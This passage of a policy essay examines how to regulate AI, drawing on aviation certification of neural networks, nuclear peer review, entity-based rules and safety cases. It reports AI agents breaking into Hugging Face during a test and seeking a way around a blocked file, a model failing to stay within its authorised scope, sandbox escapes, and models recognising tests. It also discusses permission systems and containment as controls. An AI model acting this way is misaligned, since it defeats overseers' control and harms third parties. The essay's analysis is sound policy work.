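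People without access share some of this benefit, because when Microsoft or Apple repairs a flaw, every customer who installs the update gains. The restriction most disadvantages organisations that maintain their own software and were not chosen. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, but by June it had admitted about 200 organisations. According to The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026), Project Glasswing had no Indian members at first, and the industry association Nasscom reportedly complained that Indian companies maintain code used worldwide. Anthropic included organisations in India in its June expansion.

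Filters on the public versions can also block legitimate work. OpenAI warned that Astra's safety checks might stop defensive security work and tasks unrelated to security. Fable blocks penetration testing and most biology research. Independent researchers also need a company's permission to check its claims about a restricted model, although outside bodies, including the AI Security Institute and METR, tested the November models before release.

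A limit on access is therefore only partly like a pressure limit. Having fewer users means fewer possible attackers, but it also leaves more flaws unrepaired, much as a steamboat with too little steam could be swept into the shore. The best level of access probably rises over time, because attackers get closer every month to having the same tools. Anthropic's gradual expansion of access fits this, although companies that choose their own testers also have other motives. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI regards sales of defensive security tools as a critical source of revenue.

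More access alone would not make software safe. Anthropic says the slowest part of fixing software is now verifying flaws, reporting them and installing the repairs. If that is right, a developer gains little by holding back a model for six months unless somebody pays people to do this work.

### What the law requires

As of early December 2026, no American federal law requires a developer to restrict the release of a capable model. President Trump's executive order of 2 June invited developers to give the government a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got it. A clause in the order rules out compulsory licensing or advance approval, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models*. Under the order, the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using classified tests of hacking ability (Morrison Foerster,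 *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*). Developers may also choose their early partners together with the government, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The accord that technology executives signed with Trump in September is also voluntary (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

Officials can still restrict releases case by case. The June order on Anthropic rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. That law lets the government control particular technologies but sets no general standard for releasing AI models. In Europe, Article 93 of the AI Act allows the Commission to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Developers do not have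 to limit access until the Commission uses this power.

Congress has begun to consider a standing requirement. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe three bills that would let a regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model is released, which they think would formalize what the Trump administration already does in practice. They consider the draft SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months, more than twice the longest estimated lag between closed and open models.

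## Limiting what a learned system is used for

A regulator can approve a learned system for only one purpose, under stated conditions. Vetting users is not a substitute, because even an honest user may use a model for a task it does badly. Aviation regulators have been working out how to grant such approvals because manufacturers want to put neural networks into aircraft, and nobody can write a line-by-line specification for a neural network.

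### Why ordinary software approval does not fit

Regulators approve conventional aircraft software largely by checking how engineers developed it, since no test can confirm a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours. That check relies on tracing requirements to code, which does not work for a neural network. According to the FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the network's most detailed requirements are its weights, often thousands of them, and an engineer cannot trace any of them to a requirement for the system or the aircraft.

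Failure modes and effects analysis has the same problem. The FAA, which has decades of experience listing failures, warns that a learned component's abnormal behaviour may not be identified, "or even identifiable". This matches the objection's point about failures that nobody can list.

*Governing AI with Existing Authorities* (Corrigan, Daniels and colleagues, 2024), a study from a Georgetown University research centre, concluded that the FAA already has the legal powers it needs over AI in aircraft but lacks a suitable method for approving it. The FAA's software approval process assumes repeatable results, complete traceability and thorough tests of typical inputs, and it does not consider the quality of training data.

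The FAA tries to narrow the gap by dividing the problem in two. A finished network is a mathematical function, and existing standards cover programming a known function onto a chip. Engineers still have to show that the function itself is safe. The FAA and NASA are studying whether engineers could do this by arguing for three properties: intent (the designers defined the right behaviour), correctness (the system behaves that way) and innocuity (anything else it does is acceptably harmless). The FAA considers innocuity the hardest to show for AI.

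Mark Roboff, who chaired an industry committee on AI standards, suggested another approach in Aviation Week's *How To Demonstrate AI System's Safety*. Regulators could examine a network's training data and its performance in simulators, much as examiners license pilots after training and a check flight without studying their neurons. But examiners have a lifetime's knowledge of how people generalise. A network that lands well on ten runways might fail on an eleventh that a pilot would recognise, because of an unusual shadow across it. The FAA tells engineers not to think of AI as a person, partly because AI malfunctions differ from human ones.

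### Systems that stop learning before approval

The FAA separates "learned" AI, which engineers train and then freeze, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. Regulators can examine a frozen system once, as part of the aircraft's design. If the manufacturer retrains it on data from real flights, the new version needs its own approval. A system that keeps learning has no fixed version to examine, and it might learn something false and become less safe than the system regulators approved. In 2024 the FAA expected methods for such systems to remain at the research stage for more than three years. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2024) also limits its guidance to models frozen at the time of approval.

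Freezing a network restores some of the stability that, according to the objection, AI lacks. Every aircraft of a type then runs the same network, so an hour flown in one is evidence about the others.

Developers of large language models also freeze the weights of each released version, but this has less effect on how the model behaves. An agent's next action depends on the conversation so far, its stored notes and its connected tools, all of which change from one task to the next.

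### Low-consequence functions first

Engineers assign each aircraft function a level from A, where a failure would be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. EASA says it will at first accept networks trained on labelled examples only for functions at level C or below. A failure at level C is "major", such as one that greatly increases the pilots' workload. For systems that look for patterns in unlabelled data, the limit is level D, because methods for checking them are less mature. EASA's guidance does not yet cover reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, or systems with full authority to make and carry out decisions.

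This is a conservative rule. EASA has little operating experience with learned components, so it set the limit two levels below the worst consequences. Like the 1950 exclusion distance for reactors, the rule depends on how bad a failure could be, whatever its cause. To apply it, engineers have to know what the component can affect, and in an aircraft they usually do.

The FAA also wants companies to start with functions whose failure would have minor effects, and to gain experience on experimental aircraft and small drones. That experience should show engineers how learned components fail, but it isn't enough by itself to justify moving to level A. Under the rule of thumb used earlier for aircraft testing, a million hours without a failure shows with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about three per million hours. That upper bound is 3,000 times the limit for a catastrophic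 failure.

Written standards have taken longer than the industry hoped. SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, formed a joint committee on AI in 2019. About a year later, Roboff wrote that the committee aimed to produce a way of certifying AI by autumn 2022, and that EASA hoped for the first certified AI component by 2025. By late October 2026 the committee had published two reports, one on the gaps in existing standards and one on terminology. The terminology report, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2024), expressly offers no safety guidance. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard itself, ED-324, as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

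SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, describes a draft standard that covers only frozen networks trained on labelled examples, up to level C. The draft leaves out information security and human factors, although human factors were central to the 737 MAX crashes. Its first ballot had drawn about 1,800 comments. According to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a paper on AI chips for aircraft, regulators are expected to accept the standard as a way of showing compliance.

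Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* says AI already supports airline operations but still faces certification problems in safety-critical roles, and it gives no example of an approved component. The closest example in the FAA's roadmap is ACAS X, the newest standard for the equipment that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its designers replaced the older system's scenario-based logic with weighted risk models developed through machine learning. However, ACAS X is a weak precedent for neural networks because the onboard equipment looks up its advice in a table computed in advance.

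### A camera that helps pilots land

One use case in EASA's guidance is a visual landing system, which the agency studied with the Swiss company Daedalean. A simplified version can illustrate how an operating domain works. A camera photographs the ground ahead, and a neural network finds the corners of the runway in each picture. Conventional software then calculates whether the aircraft is above, below or to one side of the correct path, and a display shows the pilots the result.

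The manufacturer might propose this operating domain:

| Condition | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Runway | Paved, dry, with painted markings |
| Distance to runway | 3 to 0.5 nautical miles |
| Approach angle | 2.5 to 3.5 degrees |
| Light | Daylight, sun at least 10 degrees above the horizon |
| Visibility | At least 8 kilometres |
| Function | Advice to pilots, no connection to the controls |

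EASA asks applicants to account for conditions that depend on each other. On a landing approach, for example, the range of approach angles puts the aircraft between about 800 and 1,110 feet up at 3 miles from the runway, and between about 130 and 190 feet up at half a mile. A height of 160 feet is normal at half a mile but dangerously low at 3 miles, so a single height range for all distances would be misleading.

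The domain also determines what data engineers need. If they divide six conditions into five bands each, there are 5^6, or 15,625, combinations, and 100 pictures of each would total about 1.6 million. Adding snow cover and rain on the lens, with five bands each, would raise the total to about 39 million. A narrow domain makes it practical to collect representative data. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023), a paper with an Airbus co-author, proposes defining aircraft domains by the data a system may encounter, whereas developers of self-driving cars usually work from scenarios.

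During a flight, conventional software checks whether the aircraft's position, the time and the reported weather are within the permitted ranges. If any of them is not, the display goes blank and alerts the pilots. They can then look out of the window, use radio guidance if the runway has it, or break off the landing and climb away.

The network could also fail inside its domain, for example by mistaking a taxiway for the runway. The software could compare the camera's result with the satellite position and withdraw the advice if they disagree. The FAA is still researching monitors of this kind, and asks why a backup that can guarantee safe performance should not be used all the time. In this example the backups are safe but less useful, because many runways have no radio guidance, satellite signals can fail, and an aircraft that climbs away still has to land.

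The same network would fall under a different level in fog. In daylight the pilots can see the runway and should notice bad advice, so its effect might count as major. If they cannot see the runway, the same advice could cause a crash, and EASA would not currently accept the system. The operating domain therefore limits both the likelihood and the consequences of an error. But this reasoning depends on how quickly pilots notice a problem, which Boeing misjudged with MCAS.

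Engineers have to test the network throughout this domain, rather than only at its edge as inspectors did with steam pressure. Better visibility usually helps the network, but a clear day also brings glare and hard shadows. Testing the whole domain is practical because the domain is small.

### Agents whose tasks nobody lists

The landing system has one kind of input and one output, while a general-purpose agent accepts almost any text, uses whatever tools people connect to it and receives tasks its developer did not anticipate. Even for aircraft, the FAA treats it as an open research question whether a designer can describe a learned system's environment well enough. EASA's current limits would also exclude most agents, since developers train them partly by reinforcement learning and many work for long periods without supervision.

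A company can limit a product built on a general model to a narrow domain. An airline, for example, might let an agent change bookings and nothing else. The airline then knows which records the agent can reach and how much damage a wrong change would do. The model itself is still general, and another company can connect it to a bank account or a power station.

Corrigan and colleagues recommend relying on existing regulators, at least in the near term, because the FAA knows aircraft and other agencies know their own industries. They acknowledge that some general chatbots may not fall under any one agency.

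### Rules attached to uses

Stanovsky and colleagues, who argue that no benchmark can show how a deep learning model will behave on new requests, also want regulators to focus on uses, which they would divide into two tiers. Where a malfunction would be too serious to risk, as in medical devices or border control, a person would have to actively oversee the system and take responsibility, however well it had scored in tests. Models used for purposes such as games and spam filtering would carry warning labels, like those on cigarettes, describing how they can fail. Regulators would assign uses to tiers and would not have to examine every new model.

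Keeping the tests secret would not make benchmarks reliable, because developers revise a model until it passes, and with enough attempts an unsafe model is likely to pass by luck. If an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing on each attempt, the chance of at least one pass in 20 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

Human approval is a sensible precaution when one person makes a few important decisions, but it works less well when AI agents act quickly. The agents in the Hugging Face incident exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Reviewing each for 30 seconds would take one person about 580 hours, or more than 14 working weeks. Stanovsky and colleagues themselves worry that overseers will become a "rubber stamp". Corrigan and colleagues report similar concerns that busy air traffic controllers may defer to automated advice. Requiring approval only for actions that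 are hard to reverse would reduce the workload, but somebody would have to identify those actions in advance.

The EU AI Act also regulates AI systems by use. It bans some uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring. Providers of systems for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, will have to test and document them and design them so that people can oversee them. Most other uses carry only transparency duties or none. Under Article 25, a company that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use can become subject to the provider's duties.

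The Act is less strict than the two-tier proposal because it allows high-risk systems to act without a person approving each decision. It also relies more on testing. Stanovsky and colleagues object that it encourages benchmarks without explaining how to make them reliable. If they are right that regulators can learn so little from testing, the Act's high-risk category gives less protection than it appears to. The landing system suggests they overstate the problem for narrow uses, where engineers can sample the whole domain and a monitor can switch the system off outside it.

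The EU's AI Act regulates specific uses of AI, but it also has separate duties for general-purpose models, because such a model can cause harm through uses that its developer never declared, including crimes. The strictest of these duties apply to models trained with compute above a set threshold. The Act largely exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, but testing can also cause harm, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

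### Whether an agent stays within its scope

An operating domain protects people only if the system stays inside it. The landing system cannot take over flying the aircraft, but an agent with general software skills can try to reach systems it has no permission to use. In late September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In OpenAI's internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

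This is strong evidence against relying on an agent to respect a stated scope. The tests were OpenAI's own, but the company had a commercial reason to release the model, so an unfavourable result is more credible than a favourable one would be. OpenAI had already built a test for this problem, on which the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, scored 0%. It knew about the failure and was working to prevent it, but could not make the next model reliable. Its decision to shelve the model shows that a company can make staying within scope a condition of release, though enforcing that condition also depends on tests.

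Defenders of scope limits can reply that the limit should not depend on the model complying with it. A company can give an agent an account that opens only certain files and programs, and ordinary software can refuse every other request. EASA describes a similar "allocation scheme" for aircraft, in which a system that manages altitude, for example, might have access to the flaps and engine thrust but to nothing unrelated to altitude. Because the software that checks permissions is not a neural network, engineers can specify it, trace it to its requirements and test it by established methods.

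Permissions can also cap harm, and nobody can calculate such a cap from training compute. If an agent may issue at most 50 refunds a day of up to €200 each, the company cannot lose more than €10,000 a day through refunds, whatever goes wrong inside the model. A company that can tolerate a loss of €50,000 a day then has a safety factor of 5.

The calculation becomes harder as the agent gets more permissions, because permissions that are harmless alone can be dangerous together. An agent that can read confidential files and send email can leak the files. Twenty permissions make 190 pairs to consider, plus larger combinations. A permission also allows both good and bad uses of an action, so an agent that can send honest email can also send fraudulent email.

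The checking software can have flaws too. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a service that was supposed to give them only approved software packages. A model that is better at finding security flaws needs stronger barriers, so a permission system that contained one model may not contain its successor. Fewer permissions usually reduce the possible harm, as lower pressure reduced the stress on a boiler, but a restriction can also lead an agent to look for a way around it. The message exchange among OpenAI's agents began when one of them could not get a file it needed.

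Regulators can require a bank or an airline to restrict its AI agents, and can inspect the result. They have much less control over someone who downloads a model's weights and runs it without restrictions.

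## Rules on developers instead of models

The fourth reply to the objection is to put the rules on developers instead of models. A company has to train a model before anyone can download its weights, and regulators can reach that company's offices, staff and money. A regulator who cannot specify a safe model may still be able to specify how a careful developer works: which risks the developer must assess before training, who checks the assessment and what the developer must report. Like limits on access, such rules fall outside premise 1.

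### Process assurance in aircraft software

Aviation regulators already approve conventional software this way, under the DO-178C standard. According to *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C*, the software's level, from A to E, determines which objectives the developer has to meet. For some of them, as the engineering software company Ansys explains, somebody other than the person who produced the item must check it. The standard sets these numbers:

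| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives with an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 |

Under the standard, software teams do more work where a failure would do more harm, without having to estimate how likely the failure is. But it sets no limit with a margin, so it is not a conservative rule in the strict sense. It also does not convert its levels into failure rates. The FAA allows a major failure about once in 100,000 hours and a catastrophic one about once in a billion hours, a 10,000-fold difference. Nobody has shown that nine more objectives and 25 more independent checks make software 10,000 times as reliable.

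The method also depends on classifying the software at the right level, which Boeing failed to do for MCAS on the 737 MAX because it misjudged the consequences of a false activation.

### Judging the people who build aircraft

Downer (2009) argues in *Watching the Watchmaker* that the FAA relies on people even more than its rules suggest, because it cannot fully judge an aircraft and so quietly judges the engineers who build it.

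One of his examples is a test in which engineers fire birds from a cannon into a running engine. The birds have to hit the engine at its most vulnerable point, but that point depends on their mass and speed and on how the blades bend. The FAA chose 200 knots, arguing that faster birds would stress the blades less. Critics wanted 250 knots, the speed limit for aircraft below 10,000 feet, and the pilots' association doubted the FAA's argument. Engineers have to settle many such questions by judgement.

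The FAA depends for that judgement on the manufacturers' own employees, whom it appoints as deputies. Downer cites figures from government auditors showing about three deputies for each FAA certification employee in 1980 and eleven in 1992. In 1993 the auditors concluded that the FAA was delegating between 90% and 95% of its regulatory activities. The FAA still chooses the deputies, trains them and oversees their work. It also learns through constant contact who is competent and honest, and it can usually tell when respected engineers have serious doubts about a design. Downer calls this second-order regulation.

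The manufacturer pays the deputies, which looks like a conflict of interest. Several official reviews dismissed the concern because manufacturers also want safe aircraft. For example, after a series of accidents in the 1970s and 1980s, airlines cancelled options to buy the DC-10, and its manufacturer eventually had to merge with Boeing. Downer finds this argument credible but incomplete, because companies that stake their future on a new design are under pressure to accept more risk.

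AI developers have weaker incentives of this kind. Downer quotes the sociologist Charles Perrow, who wrote that safety is profitable in aviation partly because the victims are neither hidden nor delayed. Harm from AI could be both hidden and delayed. If criminals use a model to break into a hospital's computers, the public may never learn which company made the model. An AI regulator would also lack the FAA's long familiarity with its industry. The FAA and its predecessors have used deputies in some form since the 1920s.

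A regulator that relies on an industry's experts tends to adopt their idea of safety. Aircraft engineers mostly define a safe aircraft as one that does not crash. According to Downer, this has made it harder for the FAA to require smoke hoods or backward-facing seats, which could help passengers survive a crash.

### Peer review in the nuclear industry

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had traditionally left the management of plants to their owners, and INPO largely filled this gap. Its first chief executive, Eugene Wilkinson, was a retired admiral from the nuclear navy, which had an exceptional safety record.

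The NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) includes INPO's description of its own work. INPO has a budget of about $110 million, mostly from members' dues, and about 375 staff, some of them on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months. The industry also expected to lend INPO about 650 people for short assignments in 2025, including plant evaluations. A mechanic or operator from one plant can therefore examine how another plant does the same job.

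NRC inspectors check whether a plant complies with federal rules. INPO's teams compare it with standards of excellence that often go beyond those rules, and look at whether managers and staff put safety first. They discuss their findings with the utility's chief executive at the end of each evaluation. The plant receives a written report and a numerical rating, and INPO later checks whether it has fixed the problems.

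GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a review by Congress's auditors, found that INPO had no legal authority over utilities, but INPO has several kinds of leverage. If a member does not respond to criticism, INPO's chief executive can go to the member's chief executive, then to its board, and finally suspend its membership. INPO also gives its reports to the industry's mutual insurer, and the commentator Devanney argues that a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance. Because American utilities share the cost of a large accident, each has a financial reason to worry about the others. If INPO learns that a plant has broken federal rules without reporting it, it makes sure the NRC finds out.

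Many observers think the system worked. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* describes self-regulation as surprisingly successful in transforming the industry's safety. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* reports that the presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill gave INPO as its main example for offshore drilling. Claims Journal (2010) reported that any similar body for oil companies would supplement strong federal regulation. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry*, from the trade association NEI, reports that every INPO and NRC performance indicator improved over 20 years, and that estimated risk at a sample of plants fell by a factor of 3 to 7.

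These figures cannot separate INPO's effect from that of the NRC, which tightened its own rules after the same accident. The absence of another American meltdown is also weak evidence. American reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since 1979. At the worldwide rate of about one serious accident per 2,900 reactor-years, they would have had 1.6 accidents on average and about a 21% chance of having none.

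In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found severe corrosion in the lid of the reactor vessel. NIRS, which campaigns against nuclear power, points out that the NRC's oversight programme had no adverse indicator or inspection finding for the plant at the time. NIRS was criticising the NRC, but INPO also evaluated American plants and had not prevented the corrosion.

INPO's members keep its reports on individual plants confidential and try to keep them out of lawsuits. Staff may speak more openly as a result, but outsiders cannot check the ratings. In 1991 GAO recommended that the NRC publish its own safety notices even when INPO had already sent similar ones to utilities, so that the public would have the information, and the NRC did so.

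### An INPO for AI

David Victor, a professor of public policy, recommended an AI version of INPO in the Los Angeles Times in September 2026. He sits on INPO's independent advisory board, so he knows the organisation well but has a stake in it. He thinks regulation has two functions, learning about new risks and punishing companies that break rules, and that INPO succeeded because it focused on learning. A handful of American companies control most of the market for the most capable models, so an AI version could start with a few members.

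Victor acknowledges that AI companies would be reluctant to lend their best engineers to a reviewer, because they fear losing the engineers or trade secrets. He suggests hiring engineers who care about safety and paying them well. He also thinks self-regulation usually depends on the fear that government will impose something stricter, and that the US government has lost much of its ability to threaten this credibly.

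The comparison is weaker on insurance and competition. AI companies do not insure one another against disasters, and they compete much more directly than the utilities that founded INPO did. A developer might gain customers if a rival has an accident. But a disaster at one company could still bring regulation on all of them, which is the shared danger Victor emphasises.

Reviewers of nuclear plants also had more points of comparison, because hundreds of people had operated similar equipment for years and could recognise a badly run control room. Reviewers from rival AI companies could recognise lax security or a careless test, but they have little experience of which working practices keep a very capable model safe.

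### Regulating large developers as entities

A regulator could also apply the law to the largest developers directly. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, compare AI with drug-making and banking. Regulators can approve a drug as a product because what the manufacturer does after shipping it doesn't usually make it more dangerous. They supervise the whole bank because a failure in one department can make a safe product risky overnight. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI companies resemble banks in this respect.

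They give the familiar objections to compute thresholds, but they mainly argue that some dangers do not come from any single model. A spy might steal a training method that lets another country build powerful systems, or a disloyal employee might sabotage a company's safety tests. Dozens of small models working together might be as dangerous as a large one. A developer might also have a very capable agent that knows nothing about biological weapons and a weaker model that does know about them. Each might pass its own test, but connecting them could create a new danger.

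Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that lawmakers can define a new model, because developers fine-tune models, combine them and change their scaffolding all the time. Requiring a full report for every small change would be unmanageable, but a looser definition might miss the change that mattered. If a law applied only to models with dangerous properties, a developer could avoid it by not looking for those properties.

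As an illustration, they suggest covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research and development. The threshold could instead count only spending on compute. Companies change more slowly than models, so legislators would have to revise this threshold less often than one based on models. To stop a company from avoiding the rules by dividing its spending among subsidiaries, courts and regulators could use existing methods for treating related companies as one.

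They deliberately take no position on how strict the duties should be. At the light end, covered companies would disclose their riskiest activities, reporting regularly on new abilities or dangerous tendencies in any system they were training, storing or using, and reporting major decisions between those reports. Stricter versions could require a chief risk officer who answers to the board, or independent auditors for the riskiest decisions. The strictest would resemble nuclear regulation, with licences, constant inspection and security clearances for staff.

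The break-in at Hugging Face a year later fits their argument. It involved an unreleased model, many cooperating agents and staff who let the test continue. A rule about released models would not have covered most of this, but a duty to report serious internal events could have covered the warning signs in May, if OpenAI had recognised them as serious.

The $1 billion figure determines which companies are covered, much like the rising compute thresholds that Erben and colleagues recommend. It does not mark the point where harm begins. Any conservative limit would have to come from the duties placed on those companies, such as a ban on connecting their most capable agents to the internet during hacking tests.

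### Laws, pledges and proposals by late 2026

American states have combined the two kinds of trigger in laws that consider both training compute and company size. Ball and Ramakrishnan see this kind of mixture as a sensible step towards entity-based regulation.

| Measure | Main requirement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Published safety framework and incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
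| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Passed 2026 |
| White House accord | Internal controls and outside auditors | Voluntary, signed September 2026 |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside evaluators inside the company | Pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI |
| OpenAI's proposal | Safety cases before large training runs | Proposed September 2026 |

SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers. Each developer writes and publishes its own safety framework, and the law forbids it to make false statements about whether it follows that framework. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

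SB 315 adds outside audits, but not until 2028. The voluntary White House accord could bring auditors in sooner. According to AP, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer for an outside organisation. Amodei called for such evaluators in September 2026, and according to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to the idea and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days at OpenAI. An evaluator who had been there since May might have connected the notes in the package service with the June alert and the July crash. Embedded evaluators could also learn which teams take safety seriously, which is the kind of knowledge Downer thinks the FAA relies on. Victor objects that Amodei's version is not independent enough. If the developer can choose the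 evaluators, limit what they see and end the arrangement, the evaluators may hesitate to report bad news.

### How a safety case handles unlisted failures

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose. British regulators already require them for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. Under OpenAI's proposal, a developer would have to make one before a large training run, rather than rely on others to find faults after release.

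If a regulator only lists forbidden failures, any failure not on the list is allowed by default. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has to explain why the system will not cause unacceptable harm. No developer can examine every way a system could cause such harm, so the argument has to rest on something that blocks whole classes of failure at once.

Suppose a company wants to train a model that might become very good at hacking. Its main claim is that nothing the model does during training can affect computers outside the building, because the training computers have no network connection to anything else and staff inspect every file before carrying it out. As evidence, the company provides a cable inspection and the results of an outside team's attempts to get data out. The argument does not depend on whether the model cheats, follows a malicious instruction or does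 something nobody has imagined.

The developer also has to write down its assumptions and monitor them. A safety case for OpenAI's hacking tests would have stated the two assumptions that failed in May, one about the package service and one about contact between agents. A rule could then have required the company to stop testing once either failed, and to make a new safety argument before resuming, even if nobody had predicted an attack on Hugging Face.

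A safety case that rests on many assumptions can be weak even if each one is plausible. If it depends on 20 independent assumptions and each is 98% likely to be true, the chance that all of them hold is 0.98^20, or about 67%. Two separate arguments for the same conclusion would help. If each had a 10% chance of being wrong, and the errors were independent, both would be wrong only 1% of the time. But the errors may well have a common cause, just as one flood disabled several backup generators at Fukushima. A safety case makes known assumptions easier to check, but it cannot guarantee that the developer has found them all.

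A safety case written before training also cannot rely on tests of the finished model. The developer could argue from scaling laws that the model will not be capable enough to be dangerous, but those laws predict average loss much better than particular abilities. Containment is therefore the stronger argument, but it ends when the company releases the model. The Institute for Security and Technology's complaint about missing evaluation methods would apply to any safety case that relied on such methods.

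### Following the process and still failing

A developer can do everything a rule requires and still produce a dangerous model. According to Downer, aviation experts widely accept that an aircraft could meet every standard and pass every test and still be unsafe to fly. Process assurance works for aircraft software partly because engineers can learn from a long service record which steps matter.

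In *Certified Uncertain*, an essay for the American advocacy group Committee for Justice, Depp uses drug manufacturing to argue for checking the process continuously. The FDA holds that manufacturers have to build quality into a drug, because testing samples of the finished product cannot add it. Companies identify the features that determine a drug's quality, find out which conditions in the factory affect them, and keep measuring after production begins. Depp wants AI developers to work in a similar way, but he opposes a government licence, which he thinks would protect large companies from competition and give the public false confidence.

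A drug manufacturer knows, at least roughly, how temperature or contamination changes the product, and can test samples against a standard. An AI developer can record its data, rewards and compute just as carefully, but does not know which combination will produce a model that breaks out of a sandbox. So the second of the four conditions, a stable link between a parameter and harm, is missing here too. A regulator that measured the process instead of the model would not know much more about how either leads to harm.

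Auditors face a similar difficulty. A financial auditor can compare a company's accounts with the money in its bank, but an AI auditor has no comparable way to check whether a developer's precautions were enough. The AI auditor can check whether the developer ran the tests it promised, protected the weights and reported incidents. If no disaster follows, the developer may have been careful or lucky.

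Defenders could answer that smaller failures are outcomes too. Auditors could count sandbox escapes, cheating in tests and the time staff take to respond to alerts, as INPO tracks equipment failures without waiting for a meltdown. Anthropic's figures on how often its models broke out of a weakened sandbox are one example. An auditor could repeat that kind of test, but the model might recognise that it is being tested, and developers might train models to do well on whatever auditors count.

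Ball and Ramakrishnan's more modest defence is that the main task of AI regulation, at least for now, is to help the public and policymakers learn what the risks are. A disclosure duty can do that even if nobody knows which practices are safe. It would also help to create the missing record, much as early drug laws, according to Carpenter and Ezell, helped to create the conditions that later regulation needed. But disclosure would do little to reduce the present danger.

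### When developers loosen their own rules

In 2023 Anthropic pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The version that took effect in February 2026 dropped that pledge. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

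If Anthropic had trained a model without adequate safeguards in January, an auditor comparing its conduct with its policy could have recorded a violation, but the same conduct might have complied in March. Auditing a company against its own rules is of little use if it can change them when they become burdensome.

SB 53 would not have prevented such a change. A large developer that materially alters its published framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it does not need California's approval. Publicity has some value, since competitors, customers and legislators can see what the company gave up, but it did not stop Anthropic.

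Defenders can fairly reply that Anthropic's reason for the change supports binding rules. A company that pauses alone may lose its position to a less careful rival, but a rule that binds every company removes that reason to weaken it. INPO's members, for example, cannot individually rewrite the standards INPO applies to them.

A proposal in Lawfare would create an AI self-regulatory organisation with legal powers, an idea the US executive branch has been considering. All developers of the most capable models would have to belong. Its rules would have the force of law, and a company could appeal first to a supervising government agency and then to a federal court. The organisation could use the industry's expertise, but no member could excuse itself from a rule. Critics expect the industry to capture such a body, or the body to stifle innovation. The proposal would limit both risks through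 the design of the body's governance and its relationship with the agency. That relies on officials who understand the technology well enough to notice when the industry is writing easy rules, and the FAA has not solved this problem in a century of delegation.

Binding rules for the largest companies would still miss smaller ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread well beyond the leading developers, and that they have no very good answer to this. If training efficiency triples each year, training that costs $1 billion today would cost about $110 million in two years, far below their suggested threshold. They recommend spending heavily to protect essential services from AI-assisted attacks, and defenders would probably need the most capable models to do this.
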